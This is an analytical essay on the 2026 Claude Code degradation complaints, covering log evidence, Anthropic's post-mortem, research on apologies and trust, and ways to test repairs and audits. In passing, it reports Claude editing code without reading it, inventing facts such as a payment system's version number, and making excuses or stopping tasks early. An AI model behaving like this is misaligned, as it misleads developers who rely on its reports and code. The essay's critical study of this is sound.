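The log analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (copy posted by benvanik, 2026), contained some of the best evidence. It shows that Claude read 6.6 files for every edit up to 12 February, 2.8 from then until 7 March, and 2.0 over the next two weeks. An agent that edits code without reading the surrounding code is more likely to break something. But most of this fall came before 4 March, so Anthropic's three causes cannot explain it.

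Adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced on 9 February and which lets the model decide how long to reason, might help explain the decline. Cherny read five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. He reported that Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, such as the version number of a payment system, and that it was correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suggested switching adaptive thinking off while his team investigated. The user still got poor results after doing so, though another user saw a large improvement. The post-mortem does not mention adaptive thinking.

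The user's work had also changed. Judging by the published percentages, the early period contains about 1,200 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each of the next two. By March the user was running many more agents on more projects. Some of the fall in reading may therefore be due to the different tasks.

Other evidence was much weaker. The analysis emphasized a script that caught Claude making excuses or stopping early, which fired 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the user had added each phrase the script searched for in response to an incident, so the lack of earlier detections proves little. The theory that Anthropic was rationing computing power also fit the data poorly. If it were true, Claude should have reasoned more at quiet times, but after 8 March the estimated amount of reasoning was about 18% lower outside working hours.

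The most widely shared test was also weak evidence. On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% on its benchmark, and took this as proof of a downgrade. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. He calculated that the score on the six tasks common to both fell from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance. According to Anthropic's dates, none of the three faults was active on 12 April.

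### Apology and denial

People judge an apology partly by what they think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. Her references had accused her of understating a client's income on a tax return, either on purpose or because she did not know the rules. She either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics. In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accusation was true. The table shows how they rated her integrity, out of 7.

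| Accusation | Ruling | She apologised | She denied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | None | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Did it on purpose | None | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Did it on purpose | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |

The researchers' explanation is that people forgive one poor performance, since even an expert can have a bad day, but take one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character. An apology both admits guilt and promises improvement. People give more weight to the promise when the fault was ignorance and to the admission when it was deceit.

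Lying about deliberate wrongdoing hardly affected ratings of integrity once the truth came out, but students were less willing to hire the guilty accountant if she had denied the wrongdoing (2.82) than if she had apologised (4.07).

In the post-mortem, Anthropic apologised for errors of competence and denied bad intent, saying it never intentionally degrades its models. These experiments support that combination, provided the denial is true. Two of the causes fit the denial well. The bug is hard to explain as cost-cutting because it made sessions more expensive to run, and the instruction to be brief had passed the tests Anthropic chose for it.

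The effort change fits less well. Anthropic made it deliberately, and Cherny had defended it as a good balance of intelligence, speed and cost. The company can say that it changed only a setting, not the model, but that distinction doesn't help a developer whose code has got worse. "Mistake" here means a bad decision, and a user who already suspects a financial motive can read the post-mortem as an admission of one. On the evidence, Anthropic disclosed a trade-off that many people missed, then made two errors. Nothing published shows a secret downgrade, though outsiders could not have ruled one out.

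Timing mattered as well. *Denial and Empathy*, a paper on trust at work, cites research that found refusing to confirm or deny an accusation was also a poor response when integrity was in question. Anthropic's staff answered some critics, but LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for taking about seven weeks to give a full account. Denying a fault early is also risky. In the second experiment, the accountant who denied an honest error and was then found guilty scored about two points lower than the one who had apologised. Cherny was safer admitting the effort change at once than insisting that nothing had changed.

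### When the machine apologises

Chatbots also often apologise for their own mistakes. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake, apologised and corrected it. Participants chose between a bare "I'm sorry", an apology that explained the error and one that sympathised with the user. They generally preferred explanations, but they favoured sympathy after a biased answer about careers and had no clear preference after an invented academic reference.

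The explanation for the invented reference was that the chatbot writes from patterns in its training data without checking them. That also applied to the replacement it then offered, so the explanation gave the user no reason to trust the second reference more than the first. Participants were less willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after an invented reference than after a simple factual error. However, every correction in the study was right, and the researchers measured which apology people liked, not whether they relied on the chatbot afterwards.

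Most research on promises comes from studies of robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews one experiment in which a promise to do better raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which a robot that broke its promise lost more trust than one that had said nothing. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) adds that apologies, explanations and promises all stop working as failures accumulate. This matters for Anthropic because in June it admitted another "wrong tradeoff", over the hidden limits in Claude Fable 5.

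Better performance should be the most convincing repair, but no published experiment seems to have tested it with a chatbot that fails and then improves. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people needed to see the correct answers before they could tell a good adviser from a bad one, so users may not notice an improvement unless they can see results. Users may also reward effort alone, since people in one robot study reported more trust when a robot attempted a repair, even an imperfect one.

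### How to test a repair

These studies mostly count a repair as successful if trust goes up. For users, it should go up only when the product has improved.

A company could test this by randomly assigning people to a reliable or an unreliable version of its assistant, with or without the repair, and not telling them which version they have. Anthropic could have used the releases of Claude Code just before and just after it fixed the bug, on tasks where mistakes do no harm. The table shows an invented example of how many answers people accept without checking.

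| | Reliable version (90% right) | Unreliable version (60% right) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Apology | 75% | 65% | 10 points |
| Accurate record of recent results | 75% | 30% | 45 points |

With the reliable version, the apology and the record each raise acceptance by 15 points. The apology also raises acceptance by 15 points with the unreliable version, so it makes people more trusting without making them any better at judging the product. The record lowers acceptance of the unreliable version by 20 points. It therefore increases the difference in acceptance between the two versions by 15 − (−20) = 35 points, while the apology changes that difference by 15 − 15 = 0.

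If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, users of the unreliable version accept 20 wrong answers in every 100 without a repair, 26 after the apology and 12 with the record. An experiment with only the reliable version would miss the harm from the apology.

Even for the reliable version, more acceptance is good only when errors waste little time. By the earlier calculation for a two-minute check, users should accept the reliable version's answers without checking if an error wastes ten minutes. If an error wastes 100 minutes, they should check both versions, and a repair that persuades them to stop checking has failed. The test also needs a large difference in quality between the versions. If they differ by three points instead of 30, people should treat them almost alike, and only a very large experiment could distinguish a good repair from a useless one.

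### Notices, status reports, locked versions and audits

Nobody seems to have published a test like this for any of the measures users and commentators proposed, so the argument for each depends on how well it would have dealt with the faults in Claude Code.

A change notice can warn people about any change the company knows it made. Anthropic announced the effort change in a dialog box and later added notices at startup, but most users stayed on medium. Some were presumably content, and others, like the developer who lost a day, had not noticed. A changelog is even easier to miss. In April, Anthropic listed fixes to plug-in installation and image handling among many other small entries, and in November Anthropic (2026) included a change to its recommended typefaces. A notice would pass the test if it led people to check more while quality was lower, but not at other times. "We have updated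 Claude Code" would probably fail, whereas "Claude now reasons less by default, so check complex edits" might pass. A notice could not have disclosed the bug, because Anthropic did not know about it.

Status reports could help with unknown faults. Rajesh Jethwa, of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that developers most value an acknowledgement during an incident, even before anyone knows the cause. But it is hard to decide when to post a report. Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems or distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. If a status page had read "investigating" from early March to late April, users would have seen the same warning in good weeks and bad, and they might have learned to ignore it.

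Version locking lets people keep a version they have learned to judge. One commenter on Hacker News suggested dated editions that stay fixed while the company works on the next, arguing that every change undoes users' efforts to find what works. But locking also preserves faults. A developer who locked Claude Code in early March would have avoided the bug, while one who locked it on 1 April would have kept the bug after everyone else had the fix. Locking the program on a user's computer also doesn't necessarily freeze the model or any settings the company controls from its servers. A fair test of locking would give people time to learn a version's weaknesses, then compare those who keep it with those who receive an unannounced update.

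Outside audits don't depend on the company's word. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a service that runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code. To be distinguishable from chance, a change has to reach about 13.8 points in one day's results, 4.8 points in a week's, or 2.3 points in four weeks'. The instruction to be brief lasted about four days. Over that period the threshold would be roughly six or seven points, so the service would have missed a 3% drop.

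In a January discussion of the tracker, Thariq Shihipar confirmed that Claude Code had had a fault from 26 to 28 January. But a co-author of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding tasks, thought much of the movement in the tracker's scores could be noise, and recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. More tasks would still not expose every fault. The March bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so an auditor who ran each task straight through would never have triggered it. To find faults like that, the auditor would have to leave some test sessions idle, as developers do.
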